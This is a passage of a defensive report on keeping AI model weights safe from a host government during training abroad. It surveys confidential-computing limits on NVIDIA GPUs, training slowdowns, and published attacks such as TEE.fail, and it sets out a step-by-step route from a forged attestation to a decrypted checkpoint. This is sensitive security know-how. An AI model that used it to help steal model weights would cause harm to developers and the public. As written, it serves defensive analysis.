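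The lack of encryption in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) matters much more when the attacker has the chip. HBM sits in stacks next to the processor, in the same package, and connects to it through very fine wiring. Someone who managed to tap that wiring could read the weights directly, whereas if the GPU encrypted its memory, they would also have to extract a key from the processor.

They would have to do it on a live chip, though, because HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and the firmware wipes it at every reset. They would also need many chips, since an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and two terabytes of weights would fill 25 of them, even before counting training data. A host that seizes a running cluster has plenty of chips to try this on, but it has to keep them running throughout.

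Jain and colleagues propose a partial remedy in software. Their system scatters the weights across HBM and shuffles their order, so that a raw copy of the memory is hard to reassemble into a model. They describe the aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and a host that obtained the map of the weights' locations could undo the scrambling. They leave training for future work, partly because they assume that training clusters are more tightly controlled than the places where models are served, an assumption that fails when the host government is the adversary.

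### The IBM and Ohio State study of the H100

Outsiders have to take much of NVIDIA's design on trust because the company publishes few specifications and keeps most of the software closed. Gu and colleagues checked what they could, using a server with AMD CPUs and eight H100s. They gave the confidential virtual machine only one GPU because their setup did not support more.

The researchers modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record every exchange with the GPU. To study the closed-source parts, they replaced the software libraries those parts call with altered versions and observed the calls. They compared the results with NVIDIA's patents, then examined the system from outside the confidential virtual machine, as a dishonest operator would.

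In one test, the researchers scanned the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that hold its settings and status. An operator can normally read these through a 16-megabyte window on the PCIe connection. The researchers' program read the whole window four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero.

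The remaining 1,042 locations still returned a value. Some have to stay readable so that the operator can manage the card, but NVIDIA has not published what each one does, and Gu and colleagues ask it to. The scan shows that the firewall works on a large scale, but not that these locations are harmless. The program only read them, so it did not test what would happen if an operator wrote to them.

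The researchers also examined the commands that the driver sends to the GPU's management processors through shared memory that the operator can see. NVIDIA encrypts the content of each command but not its metadata, such as the sequence number, the length, and the pointers that mark which command comes next.

Finding these labels in a large memory turned out to be easy. The driver keeps a table of addresses whose first entry is the table's own address, so an attacker can scan memory page by page until a page begins with its own address. The table then leads to every command in the queue. The lengths can reveal the types of some commands, and an attacker might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers.

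Gu and colleagues also found smaller weaknesses. In 4,394 transfers between the CPU and the management processor, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than the small ones, so someone timing them could estimate their size. When the driver orders the GPU to erase memory, the order is signed but not encrypted, and the signal that the erasure is complete is unprotected. An operator who forged that signal might make the driver treat old data as erased when it was not. Gu and colleagues raise the possibility of tampering but do not report an attack that recovered data this way.

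None of these findings let an operator read the weights, but an operator could use the leaks to learn when a job was running and something about what it was doing, and perhaps to disrupt it. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA. They conclude in their slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

Gu and colleagues found no way to read the weights, but this is somewhat less reassuring than it sounds because they could not inspect the data path where a flaw would matter most. Of the six paths they studied, the one that carries the weights belongs to CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and its important components are closed. They could see which keys CUDA fetched but could not follow the data, so they marked both the confidentiality and the integrity of that path as unknown.

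Many of the leaks exist because data has to pass through a bounce buffer in shared memory on its way to the GPU. Blackwell's hardware supports direct link encryption, which lets a trusted GPU read the virtual machine's private memory without the buffer. That should remove some of the exposed labels. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's 590 driver still used bounce buffers on Hopper and Blackwell, and Linux gained its first support for the new method only in February 2026.

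### What NVIDIA's threat model excludes

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the platform operator should never see unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory. It would be sensible to treat a host government the same way. The document excludes physical attacks, side channels and loss of availability from the threats the system is meant to stop.

An operator can cause a loss of availability by switching the machine off, cutting its network connection, or declining to start it, and a host government can do all of these. The owner loses training time but not the weights, because a GPU reset destroys the session keys and wipes the memory.

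A side channel is an indirect signal, such as timing, power use or radio emissions, that reveals something about a computation. Disabling the performance counters removes one such signal, but an antenna next to the server could still pick up radio emissions. A host that can keep equipment in the building for months is better placed to do this than almost any other attacker. Recovering terabytes of weights from such a faint signal would be extremely slow, but recovering a short encryption key is more plausible, and the key may be all the host needs if it has already copied the encrypted checkpoints.

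NVIDIA also doesn't promise protection from the owner's own software and staff. If the software inside the confidential virtual machine has a flaw, or someone has tampered with it before NVIDIA's hardware measures it, the weights can leak even when the hardware works as designed. The document also excludes corrupt key administrators. A government may be able to get the weights by coercing one of the owner's engineers, without attacking a chip.

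NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about physical attacks. Its early article on the H100 lists them among the threats the chip guards against, while the *Trust & Threat Model* excludes them entirely. Most usefully, Nertney and Mandakolathur distinguish basic physical attacks, which the design addresses, from sophisticated ones, which it does not.

One basic attack is to probe the links outside the chip. Engineers routinely use PCIe analyzers, which sit between a card and its socket and record everything that passes. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, Hermes, which reconstructed a neural network exactly from PCIe traffic alone. In confidential mode, the same analyzer records only encrypted data, apart from labels like the ones Gu and colleagues found. A technician working for the host could attach one during a repair but would learn very little.

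The white paper also promises that devices attached to the CPU's memory modules will not leak data. That protection depends on Intel and AMD, and it has held up less well, since researchers used such a device to forge attestations in the TEE.fail experiment. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection too, and they cite a dozen papers on weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's CPU technology.

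Opening the chip package means removing its protective layers and probing the HBM or the wiring inside. Gu and colleagues leave this attack out of scope, as NVIDIA does, and say that it is technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Excluding it is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, because no cloud company is going to dismantle its own GPUs to steal from a client. But a government that has seized thousands of GPUs could ruin a few hundred while its engineers learn how to extract the weights.

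Covert copying by this route is much harder, because a GPU removed from a running server loses its weights before it reaches the laboratory. But it keeps its identity key, which the factory burned in permanently. Someone who extracted that key could sign attestation reports for a GPU with no protections. NVIDIA can revoke a stolen identity, but only if it learns of the theft, and GPUs fail so often in large clusters that the removal of one more would attract little attention. Extracting the key would be very difficult, and NVIDIA designed the chip so that only one internal processor can read it. An owner can reduce the risk cheaply by destroying failed GPUs on site and asking NVIDIA to revoke their certificates.

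### Chips from other makers

Not every frontier model trains on NVIDIA hardware. Google, Amazon and AMD also make AI accelerators (TPUs, Trainium and Instinct, respectively). Chrapek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that NVIDIA's was the only TEE for AI accelerators then entering the market on a large scale. By that account, none of the other three companies offered comparable protection for training at the time, but any of them could have added it in the more than a year since.

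AMD's SEV-SNP is one of the two technologies NVIDIA's system relies on, but it protects only the CPU. Connecting an AI chip to a confidential virtual machine does not give the chip a TEE. The chip needs its own signed attestation, a barrier that keeps the operator out of its memory, and encryption on its links to other chips. The same requirements apply to TPUs and Trainium, and a general assurance that the cloud provider's staff cannot see customer data does not meet them.

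Other chipmakers could catch up with NVIDIA fairly quickly. Gu and colleagues point to research prototypes for other kinds of AI chip, and the protocols for connecting a device securely to a confidential virtual machine are industry standards that NVIDIA does not own. Until then, a cluster that mixes protected and unprotected chips is a weak choice for training abroad. Jain and colleagues note that a single component outside the protected group is enough to break the protection. The weights would be readable wherever the unprotected chips handled them.

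## Two measurements of training under confidential computing

A frontier training run occupies an enormous cluster for weeks or months. If confidential computing doubled that time, most companies would switch it off, and anyone who controlled the servers' software could then read the weights. Confidential computing slows the serving of a model by only a few percent. For training, published results range from steps that take 11% longer to ones that take more than 80 times as long.

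### Why training suffers more than serving

Confidential computing adds almost no overhead to the arithmetic, because the GPU works on decrypted numbers. Verma and Drean (2026) explain in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that the overhead arises when data or commands leave a chip. A chip serving a model exchanges only a few kilobytes with the CPU for each token, while training moves far more data between chips.

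In each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of data, and the software calculates a correction to each weight, called a gradient, to improve the predictions. To go faster, companies train several copies of the model at once on different data. The copies have to combine their gradients before updating their weights, or their weights would diverge. For a large model, this means exchanging many gigabytes at every step.

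A common method is the ring all-reduce. Suppose three GPUs each hold a copy of the model. Each divides its gradients into chunks a, b and c, and passes chunks around a ring. In the table, a0 is GPU 0's version of chunk a, and "total a" is the sum of all three versions.

| Exchange | GPU 0 sends to GPU 1 | GPU 1 sends to GPU 2 | GPU 2 sends to GPU 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a0 | b1 | c2 |
| 2 | c2 + c0 | a0 + a1 | b1 + b2 |
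| 3 | total b | total c | total a |
| 4 | total a | total b | total c |

In the first two exchanges, each GPU adds its own version to what it receives. GPU 2, for example, receives a0 + a1 and adds a2, which completes chunk a. In the last two exchanges, the GPUs pass the finished totals around until each GPU has all three.

With encrypted links, the sender encrypts each chunk and attaches a tag that reveals tampering. The receiver checks the tag and decrypts the chunk, because it cannot add its own gradients to encrypted data. Each GPU therefore encrypts once and decrypts once per exchange, which makes eight operations in total with three GPUs and 4(*n* − 1) with *n* GPUs.

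One training step usually involves many all-reduces, because the software starts sending some gradients while the GPU is still computing others. With *k* all-reduces, each GPU performs 4*k*(*n* − 1) operations. GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, needs 142 all-reduces per step, so each GPU performs 1,704 operations when four GPUs train it.

As GPUs are added, the data each one sends grows much more slowly than the number of operations. Each GPU sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of its gradients, which is always less than double. Going from two GPUs to four triples the operations but increases the data by only half. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on whether encryption adds a long fixed delay to each message or mainly a delay for each byte.

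### The University of Southern California study

Lee, Wang and colleagues published the earlier and more discouraging result in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* in January 2025, and later revised it. They trained two image-recognition models and four small language models, with a full copy of the model on each GPU. On four GPUs, the average training step took 8.68 times as long with protection as without, and GPT-2-XL's took 41.6 times as long. On eight GPUs, the average rose to 16 times and GPT-2-XL's to 81.8 times, with security work taking up 98.8% of each GPT-2-XL step.

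These figures come from GPU programs that the researchers wrote to do the encryption and tag checking, not from NVIDIA's own encrypted links. NVIDIA had not released drivers that let several GPUs train together inside one confidential virtual machine with those links encrypted. Encryption is easy to spread across a GPU's many cores, but each stage of computing a tag needs the result of the previous one, so the researchers divided the data into many shorter chains and processed those in parallel.

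They compared their programs with a real H100 in confidential mode. Training times came within 16% for the image models and differed by an average of 1.3% for the language models. But the test used only one GPU, so it checked the link between CPU and GPU but not the gradient exchanges between GPUs that dominate the results.

Much of the slowdown came from a software setting that limits the size of each transfer. By default, the software sent GPT-2-XL's gradients in 145 transfers of 44 megabytes each, which is sensible on an ordinary cluster, where small transfers can run during computation. Lee and colleagues raised the limit so that the software made nine transfers of about 430 megabytes. Securing each larger transfer took only 1.6 times as long, and the slowdown fell from 41.6 times to 3.03 times on four GPUs, and to 1.62 times on two.

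In sharded training, each GPU stores only part of the model and fetches the rest as needed. In a test of this method on two GPUs, steps took 21% longer under confidential computing. It is closer to how companies train models too large for one GPU, so the result is probably a better guide to frontier training than the 41.6 figure, though two GPUs are very few.

### Eight B200s with NVIDIA's own encryption

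By June 2026, researchers could test confidential computing directly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran each job twice on one server with eight B200s and Intel CPUs, changing only whether the GPUs and the virtual machine were in confidential mode.

A training step of a 41-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, took 13.95 seconds without confidential computing and 15.8 seconds with it, an increase of 13%. This run used bf16, which stores each number in two bytes. For a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters, which uses only some of its weights for each token, the step time rose 11%, from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds.

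Confidential mode slowed the dense model more in FP8, a one-byte format meant to speed up training. Its step went from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds, a 1.24-fold slowdown. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to communication taking up a larger share of the step, since FP8 shortens only the computation. Their own figures don't fit this well, because the unprotected FP8 step was slightly longer than the bf16 one, and protection added 3.5 seconds to it, compared with 1.85 seconds in bf16. The cause may be the extra small operations that FP8 training often needs to keep numbers within range, since confidential mode slows each of them. This was not a well-tuned FP8 run, so it is weak evidence of what a frontier developer could achieve.

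Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing that this protection adds little overhead. The paired runs are a fair test, but the paper's headline range of 10% to 13% for training leaves out the FP8 result.

Even at the 13% figure, the same chips do about 11.7% less work, which on a $30 billion cluster like the first phase of Stargate UAE is equivalent to leaving about $3.5 billion of it idle.

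Verma and Drean measured larger losses the same month. Their company, Tinfoil, also sells confidential computing, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the losses. They fine-tuned existing models on servers with eight H200s or eight B300s and ran each setting once. The table gives their throughput losses as step times so all three studies use the same measure.

| Study | GPUs | Training job | Step time compared with no protection |
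|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 4, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, default settings | 41.6× |
| Lee and colleagues | 4, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, tuned | 3.03× |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41B dense, bf16 | 1.13× |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41B dense, FP8 | 1.24× |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 43B mixture-of-experts | 1.11× |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 1.22× |
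| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 1.48× |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 1.27× |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 1.42× |

LoRA trains only a small set of added weights. It needs less computation per step but much of the same coordination, so the fixed overhead makes up a larger share of each step. A frontier run trains all the weights, so the relevant figures are 1.22 and 1.27.

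### Why the results differ so much

The emulated encryption probably explains most of the gap. On real Blackwell hardware, Verma and Drean found that each exchange between GPUs took an extra 10 to 15 microseconds and that large transfers kept 89% of their normal speed. At 15 microseconds each, even GPT-2-XL's 1,704 operations would add only about 26 milliseconds to a step, and the shortest unprotected steps in the Southern California study took about 200 milliseconds. A fixed delay that small cannot produce a 41-fold slowdown, so the researchers' emulation must have been far slower than NVIDIA's hardware.

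The difference between the models also matters. With GPT-2-XL, memory limited each GPU to one example at a time, which left little computation to overlap with communication, whereas the 41-billion-parameter model computed for about 14 seconds per step.

The two studies also measured different traffic. Asad and Grunseid split one copy of the dense model across all eight GPUs, so the GPUs exchanged the intermediate results of a shared calculation. Because there was no second copy to synchronize gradients with, their 13% doesn't include the gradient synchronization that the Southern California study examined. A frontier run would need both kinds of exchange.

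The cause of the remaining slowdown is less clear. Asad and Grunseid attribute it entirely to encrypted communication between GPUs. But Verma and Drean found nearly the same delay per exchange on Hopper, which leaves NVLink unencrypted in its eight-GPU mode. They suspect NVIDIA's firmware does extra setup before each exchange. If they are right, a firmware update might recover some of the lost speed.

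Another performance loss on Blackwell will be harder to recover. On an ordinary server, the switch that connects the GPUs can add up their gradients itself, which saves a lot of traffic. Blackwell's protection treats the switch as untrusted and sends it only encrypted data, so it cannot do the addition, while Hopper's treats it as trusted. A switch that can add gradients can also read them, so a company worried about a host government should prefer Blackwell's arrangement even though it is slower.

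For one eight-GPU server, the 2026 measurements are a much better guide. They show an overhead of roughly 11% to 27% when training all the weights, which a company could accept if the weights were valuable enough.

### From one server to thousands

None of the three studies measured training across several servers, and a frontier run needs thousands. Lee and colleagues expected the CPUs to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs, because traffic between servers has to pass through the CPUs.

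In an ordinary cluster, GPUDirect RDMA moves data directly between network cards and GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid confirm that it is "blocked outright once GPU CC (confidential computing) is enabled". A gradient therefore has to travel from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU.

The connection between CPU and GPU is slow under confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for large transfers, with a single processor core doing nearly all the encryption for each GPU. Using more threads didn't help, and with 16 threads, transfers to the GPU fell to 5.4 gigabytes per second. This hardly matters when serving a model, because the weights stay on the GPU once loaded, but synchronizing servers during training would use the connection at every step.

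No published figure exists for the overhead that would add. The rough estimate below is this report's own and starts from Asad and Grunseid's measurements.

Suppose many servers each hold one copy of the 41-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per gradient, each copy has 82 gigabytes of gradients, or about 10 gigabytes per GPU. A ring all-reduce sends nearly twice that, about 20 gigabytes per GPU. This takes 2 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second per GPU, compared with 0.4 seconds on an unprotected network running at 50 gigabytes per second per GPU. The protected step already takes about 16 seconds.

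If the GPUs do nothing else during the transfer, a step takes about 17.8 seconds with protection and about 14.4 without. The slowdown rises from 13% to about 24%, which is still tolerable.

The mixture-of-experts model would slow down much more, by about 1.8-fold in total. It has about as many gradients but computes for only 2.4 seconds per step, so synchronization would take nearly as long as everything else. A developer could reduce the slowdown by processing more data between synchronizations, but larger batches eventually make training less efficient.

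The estimate ignores several factors, some of which would reduce the delay. Training software normally sends gradients while the GPUs are still computing, so much of the 2 seconds could add nothing to training time. This overlap may be harder in confidential mode, where Verma and Drean found that transfers meant to run in the background can force the software to wait.

Other omissions make the estimate too optimistic. It leaves out the time the CPUs need to encrypt data for the network, the delays that build up around a long ring, and congestion when all eight GPUs use their CPUs at once. It also assumes two bytes per gradient value, though many developers use four for accuracy, which would double the transfer time. The figure of 10 gigabytes per second is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the same paper Asad and Grunseid give 3.5 gigabytes per second for transfers to the GPU, compared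 with 51.6 without protection. At 3.5 gigabytes per second, synchronization would take about 6 seconds.

The time spent sending gradients matters more at frontier scale. If a developer spreads the same batch of data over four times as many servers, each copy of the model has a quarter as much to compute but just as many gradients to send. The dense model's 16-second step shrinks to about 4 seconds, while the transfer still takes 2. A frontier run under confidential computing therefore looks possible, but the slowdown would depend mostly on a connection that nobody has tested under this load.

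### What newer hardware could change

Larger protected groups, such as Vera Rubin's racks of 72 GPUs, would reduce the traffic between servers. If one copy of the 41-billion-parameter model were spread over a rack, each GPU would hold about 1.1 gigabytes of gradients, and synchronizing with other racks would take about 0.2 seconds at the B200's speed. The GPUs within the rack would exchange more data, but over the much faster NVLink.

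Vera Rubin also doubles the previous generation's network speed between racks, to 1.6 terabits (200 gigabytes) per second per GPU, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026). If confidential mode still sends everything through the CPU, this widens the gap between protected and unprotected clusters, because only the unprotected ones get faster.

Removing the detour would help most. The TDISP standard would let a confidential virtual machine admit both the GPU and the network card to its protected group, so that the two could exchange data directly. Asad and Grunseid expect this to make GPUDirect RDMA usable again, but their system did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support in June 2026.

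NVIDIA (2026) reported in November that, in the MLPerf industry benchmark, Vera Rubin trained models up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the B300. There seems to be no published comparison of training with confidential mode on and off, either on Vera Rubin or across several servers of any kind. A company considering a site abroad could resolve much of this uncertainty by running a few dozen protected servers for a week before committing.

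### Who trains this way

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it trains a frontier model inside confidential computing. The nearest known case is a smaller one mentioned by Verma and Drean, who worked with a company called Workshop Labs to measure the cost of post-training Kimi K2-Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, on Hopper GPUs. Post-training needs far less computing than the main training run, and a model whose weights anyone can download doesn't need protecting from theft.

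Some training can't use confidential computing because of the chips it runs on. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reports that Anthropic trains on Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs as well as NVIDIA's GPUs. A Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, and public documentation showed no Trainium equivalent to NVIDIA's protection.

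Confidential mode also disables detailed profiling of the GPU and makes its standard timers unreliable, so engineers would find it harder to work out why one server among thousands is slowing down the rest. A developer could do most of the tuning on an unprotected cluster in the United States, but some faults are specific to particular machines and would have to be diagnosed on the protected cluster.

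On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by other cloud companies, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA evidently expects demand for this service, which is close to what a company training abroad would need, but the launch doesn't show that anyone has used it for a full training run.

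## The TEE.fail experiment: what possession of the hardware allows

Confidential computing has to hold against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secrets from the protected memory of current Intel and AMD server processors. The attack doesn't target the GPU, but NVIDIA's system relies on the CPU's TEE to receive the owner's keys and verify the software, so a failure there could expose the weights.

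### A cheap device on the memory connection

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an interposer, a device that sits between a server's memory and its CPU and records the traffic. They report building it for under $1,000 with secondhand parts, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. According to The Hacker News (2025), theirs was the first interposer attack on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers.

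The device records only encrypted data, but the CPU always encrypts identical data at the same address to identical ciphertext. TEE.fail exploits this flaw without breaking the cipher. Suppose a program repeatedly stores either "yes" or "no" at one address. An observer sees only two ciphertexts, but after learning which one means "yes", they can read every later answer. Some cryptographic software looks up values in an order that depends on its secret key, so an observer who can recognise repeated values can work out the key.

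Intel accepted this weakness in exchange for capacity. Its older SGX technology for PCs varied the encryption with every write but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version protects up to a terabyte. A frontier training server needs far more than 512 megabytes, so it can't use the older design.

Chuang and colleagues tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6.

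The researchers attacked a fully updated Intel server that Intel's own checks rated as trustworthy and recovered the key that certifies its attestation keys. With that key, they could sign a report that made any computer appear to be a protected one. On AMD's chips, they recovered a signing key from encryption software running inside a confidential virtual machine, even with AMD's newest defence against this kind of attack switched on. They did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key.

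The researchers also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its data confidential. All of its validating computers share one master key. They extracted one computer's private key from protected memory and used it to obtain the master key, without forging any attestation.

According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, the Intel attack takes about 15 minutes. A technician who slipped into the Abu Dhabi campus couldn't count on doing it that quickly, because the researchers also modified the operating system to control what the protected software did and when. OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to control that software on Stargate UAE, so the technician would need some control over their systems as well as physical access to the hardware. A host government controls both the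 hardware and the software on servers it owns.

Two similar attacks came out shortly before TEE.fail. WireTap recorded memory traffic much as TEE.fail does, while Battering RAM made the CPU use one memory location under several addresses. Both worked only on servers with the older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

### From a forged report to the weights

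None of the three attacks stole an AI model. Stealing a checkpoint using TEE.fail would take five steps, and the researchers demonstrated only the first three.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Extract an attestation key from a genuine Intel server | Demonstrated |
| Use it to sign a report that presents an unprotected machine as a confidential virtual machine | Demonstrated |
| Add a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in a different computer | Demonstrated |
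| Persuade the owner's vault to send the checkpoint's decryption key | Inferred; WireTap did something similar on a blockchain |
| Decrypt a copied checkpoint on the unprotected machine | Inferred |

Forging the CPU's report is the decisive step, because the forger can write in whichever software fingerprints the vault expects. The signature then proves little. According to the Ritual developer, the researchers forged a report with nonsensical fingerprints, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level.

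An attacker does not need to forge the NVIDIA report. It certifies that a GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, but nothing in it tied that GPU to the virtual machine presenting the report. Chuang and colleagues could therefore present another computer's report as their own and run AI software with no protection. NVIDIA's remote service checks both chips' evidence together, so it would catch a missing report, but it might not catch a forged CPU report paired with a genuine GPU report unless the evidence also showed that the two chips were in the same server.

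No one has publicly tried this on an AI company's key vault. In the closest demonstration, WireTap, researchers used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. A vault that requires only a valid attestation would probably release its keys to an attacker in the same way. A careful owner would also check whether a training job was due to restart and whether the request came from a known machine.

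The last step is ordinary decryption. Someone with the right key and a complete checkpoint can read the weights on any computer.

If the vault accepts any genuine Intel chip, the host doesn't have to touch the owner's servers to get the decryption key. It can buy a server, extract the attestation key in its own laboratory, use it to forge a report, and send the report to Virginia. It still needs a copy of the encrypted checkpoint and a way to reach the vault, but a contractor who replaces failed drives could supply the copy.

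A host could also try to read the key from a genuine server that has already received it. This is plausible because researchers took keys directly from protected memory in both the Secret Network and AMD results. But those keys were for signing or for agreeing on a shared secret, and nobody has published the same result for the key to an AI checkpoint. Reading the weights themselves this way looks much harder. Intel describes the method as building a dictionary of "low entropy data", meaning data with few possible values, and terabytes of weights don't fit that description.

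These results apply most directly to eight-GPU servers with Intel CPUs. The GB300 and Vera Rubin racks use NVIDIA's own CPUs, which the researchers did not test, so the results don't show whether those CPUs would resist a similar attack.

### The vendors' replies, and what changed in 2026

Intel said TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). These exclusions leave a company training abroad without protection against physical attacks, which is the protection it most needs.

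Intel has also indicated that a microcode update, the usual way to correct a CPU after sale, cannot change how existing chips encrypt memory. Programmers can rewrite sensitive software so that its memory use reveals less, but The Hacker News reports that this is likely to be expensive. In September, Sakurai (2026) wrote in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a robust hardware fix was "not realistic as of 2026". Later CPUs could encrypt memory differently, so a company ordering servers for a new site should ask the manufacturer about this before signing.

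*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a way to forge AMD's attestations without any physical device. The attack targets EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation to support SEV-SNP. Each of these chips contains a secret seed from which it derives its attestation keys. AMD designed the system so that someone who breaks old firmware still can't obtain the keys for newer firmware. Shen and Qin ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploited missing write protection to recover the seed itself. An attacker who has the seed can sign a valid report for any firmware version, including one that fixes the exploited flaw.

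The attack requires full control of the server's system software and the ability to replace its firmware. A dishonest operator has both, and so would a government that seized the site. But Shen and Qin demonstrated it only on Milan processors, so an owner can avoid this particular risk by refusing to send keys to them.

### What a government could add

The parts for TEE.fail cost no more than the budget RAND assumes for amateurs, its weakest class of attacker. The researchers say hobbyists could carry out the attack. That probably understates the researchers' own expertise, but a government can hire experts. Money is therefore not much of an obstacle, and a government's other advantages matter more.

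A government can buy the server models the owner uses and practise the attack on them until it works reliably, while a university team is limited to the few machines it can afford to break.

The host also has access to the hardware before the owner does. Every server and replacement memory module sent from abroad passes through its customs, where an official can hold a shipment for a few days without arousing suspicion. During that delay, someone could fit a device or extract a key out of sight of the owner's cameras and guards.

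At the Abu Dhabi campus, an Emirati company controls the building, and the state can order people to open doors and keep quiet. This weakens the Ritual developer's argument that physical attacks are too "loud" to be a routine danger in the largest companies' data centers. The argument is persuasive when the attacker is an outsider, who would have to get past armed guards and biometric locks, install equipment on a running system, and return for the data, with several people knowing about it.

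The economic case for confidential computing has a similar problem. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing firmware, as saying that the technology is for "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". Glaze adds that a cloud company would not order its staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy the business. A host government has no such business to lose, and after TEE.fail the technical expense looks small.

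There is no evidence that anyone has used TEE.fail outside research. This is only mildly reassuring because a passive recording device leaves few traces in software and an intelligence service would not announce its success.

### What nobody has shown in public

No one appears to have published a demonstration of reading weights from the HBM inside a working GPU package, but a successful attack would yield the weights unencrypted. Jain and colleagues say that encrypting this memory would slow every access prohibitively. The RTX PRO 6000 shows that a GPU can encrypt its memory traffic, but HBM moves data much faster, and the overhead may be higher.

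TEE.fail is poor evidence that HBM would be as easy to tap, because a server's memory modules sit in sockets made for removal, whereas HBM is sealed inside the chip package. Still, experts had overestimated the price of the memory attack by a factor of about 170, which is a good reason not to rely on their judgment of what is too difficult. The lack of a published attack on HBM may reflect the cost of trying, since few academics can afford to destroy data-center GPUs for practice.

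This uncertainty matters most in an open seizure. TEE.fail would help the host less there than in covert copying, because the owner would know about the takeover and stop sending keys, even if the servers still passed attestation. Fitting an interposer also normally means switching the server off, which erases the keys and weights in its memory. Unless the host had fitted interposers beforehand, its best target would be the HBM of GPUs that were still running, where the published evidence is thinnest.

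### RAND's conditions for the fourth security level

RAND counts confidential computing towards SL4, its second-highest security level, only if the TEE includes protection against physical attacks. The TEE must also generate the key that encrypts the weights and keep that key inside. It may run only signed code that the owner has specified and audited in advance, and that code may output the model's answers but not the weights or the key.

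In 2024 RAND noted that confidential computing on GPUs did not meet the condition for physical security. Eight-GPU servers with Intel or AMD CPUs still don't meet it. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, TEE.fail worked on both companies' CPUs, and NVIDIA promises protection only against basic physical attacks. No independent physical test of Vera Rubin seems to be public, so companies should treat its compliance as unproven.

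RAND's condition on keys is hard to meet in training because when a server fails, another has to load the same checkpoint, so the decryption key can't stay inside one TEE. An owner therefore has a sensible reason to keep the key in an American vault instead, but every transfer from the vault is a chance for an attacker to obtain the key with a forged attestation. Even a key that never left the TEE would probably spend time in the CPU's external memory, where TEE.fail's device could monitor the traffic.

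The software condition also needs adapting, since RAND wrote it for a model that answers questions. A training program has to output weights whenever it saves a checkpoint. The nearest equivalent would be audited code that can write checkpoints only in encrypted form. Attestation can confirm that a machine is running this code, as long as nobody has stolen the key that signs the attestation report.

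SL4 also includes physical rules. Not even two people together should be able to reach the protected machines without further approval, and nobody may bring a phone or laptop near them. These rules would do much to prevent a TEE.fail-style attack, but only if the people enforcing them answer to the owner.

### Registering the chips

The easiest countermeasure is to keep a list of the owner's chips. Each CPU has a unique identifier that appears in its attestation evidence. In Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, an organization records this identifier and signs a certificate for it. A vault can then refuse any machine without a certificate, which adds only about five milliseconds to the check.

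The check works even against someone with a stolen attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. A key extracted from the host's own server would fail the check, so the host would have to attack one of the servers on the list, either inside the owner's site or on the way there. If the owner also recorded which GPUs belong with which CPU, the vault could reject a report from a GPU in another machine.

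Sakurai assumes, however, that attackers cannot physically reach the organization's own machines. A host government can reach them, and once it has extracted the key of a registered CPU, the list helps it, because the vault will recognise that chip as one of the owner's.

An owner can reduce the risk in transit by registering every chip in the United States and resetting its attestation identity after delivery. Any key that customs officers had extracted would no longer match the new identity. Intel supports such a reset, and its Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner certify the new identity. The protection still depends partly on trustworthy staff, who must perform the reset and confirm that the new identity belongs to the right machine.

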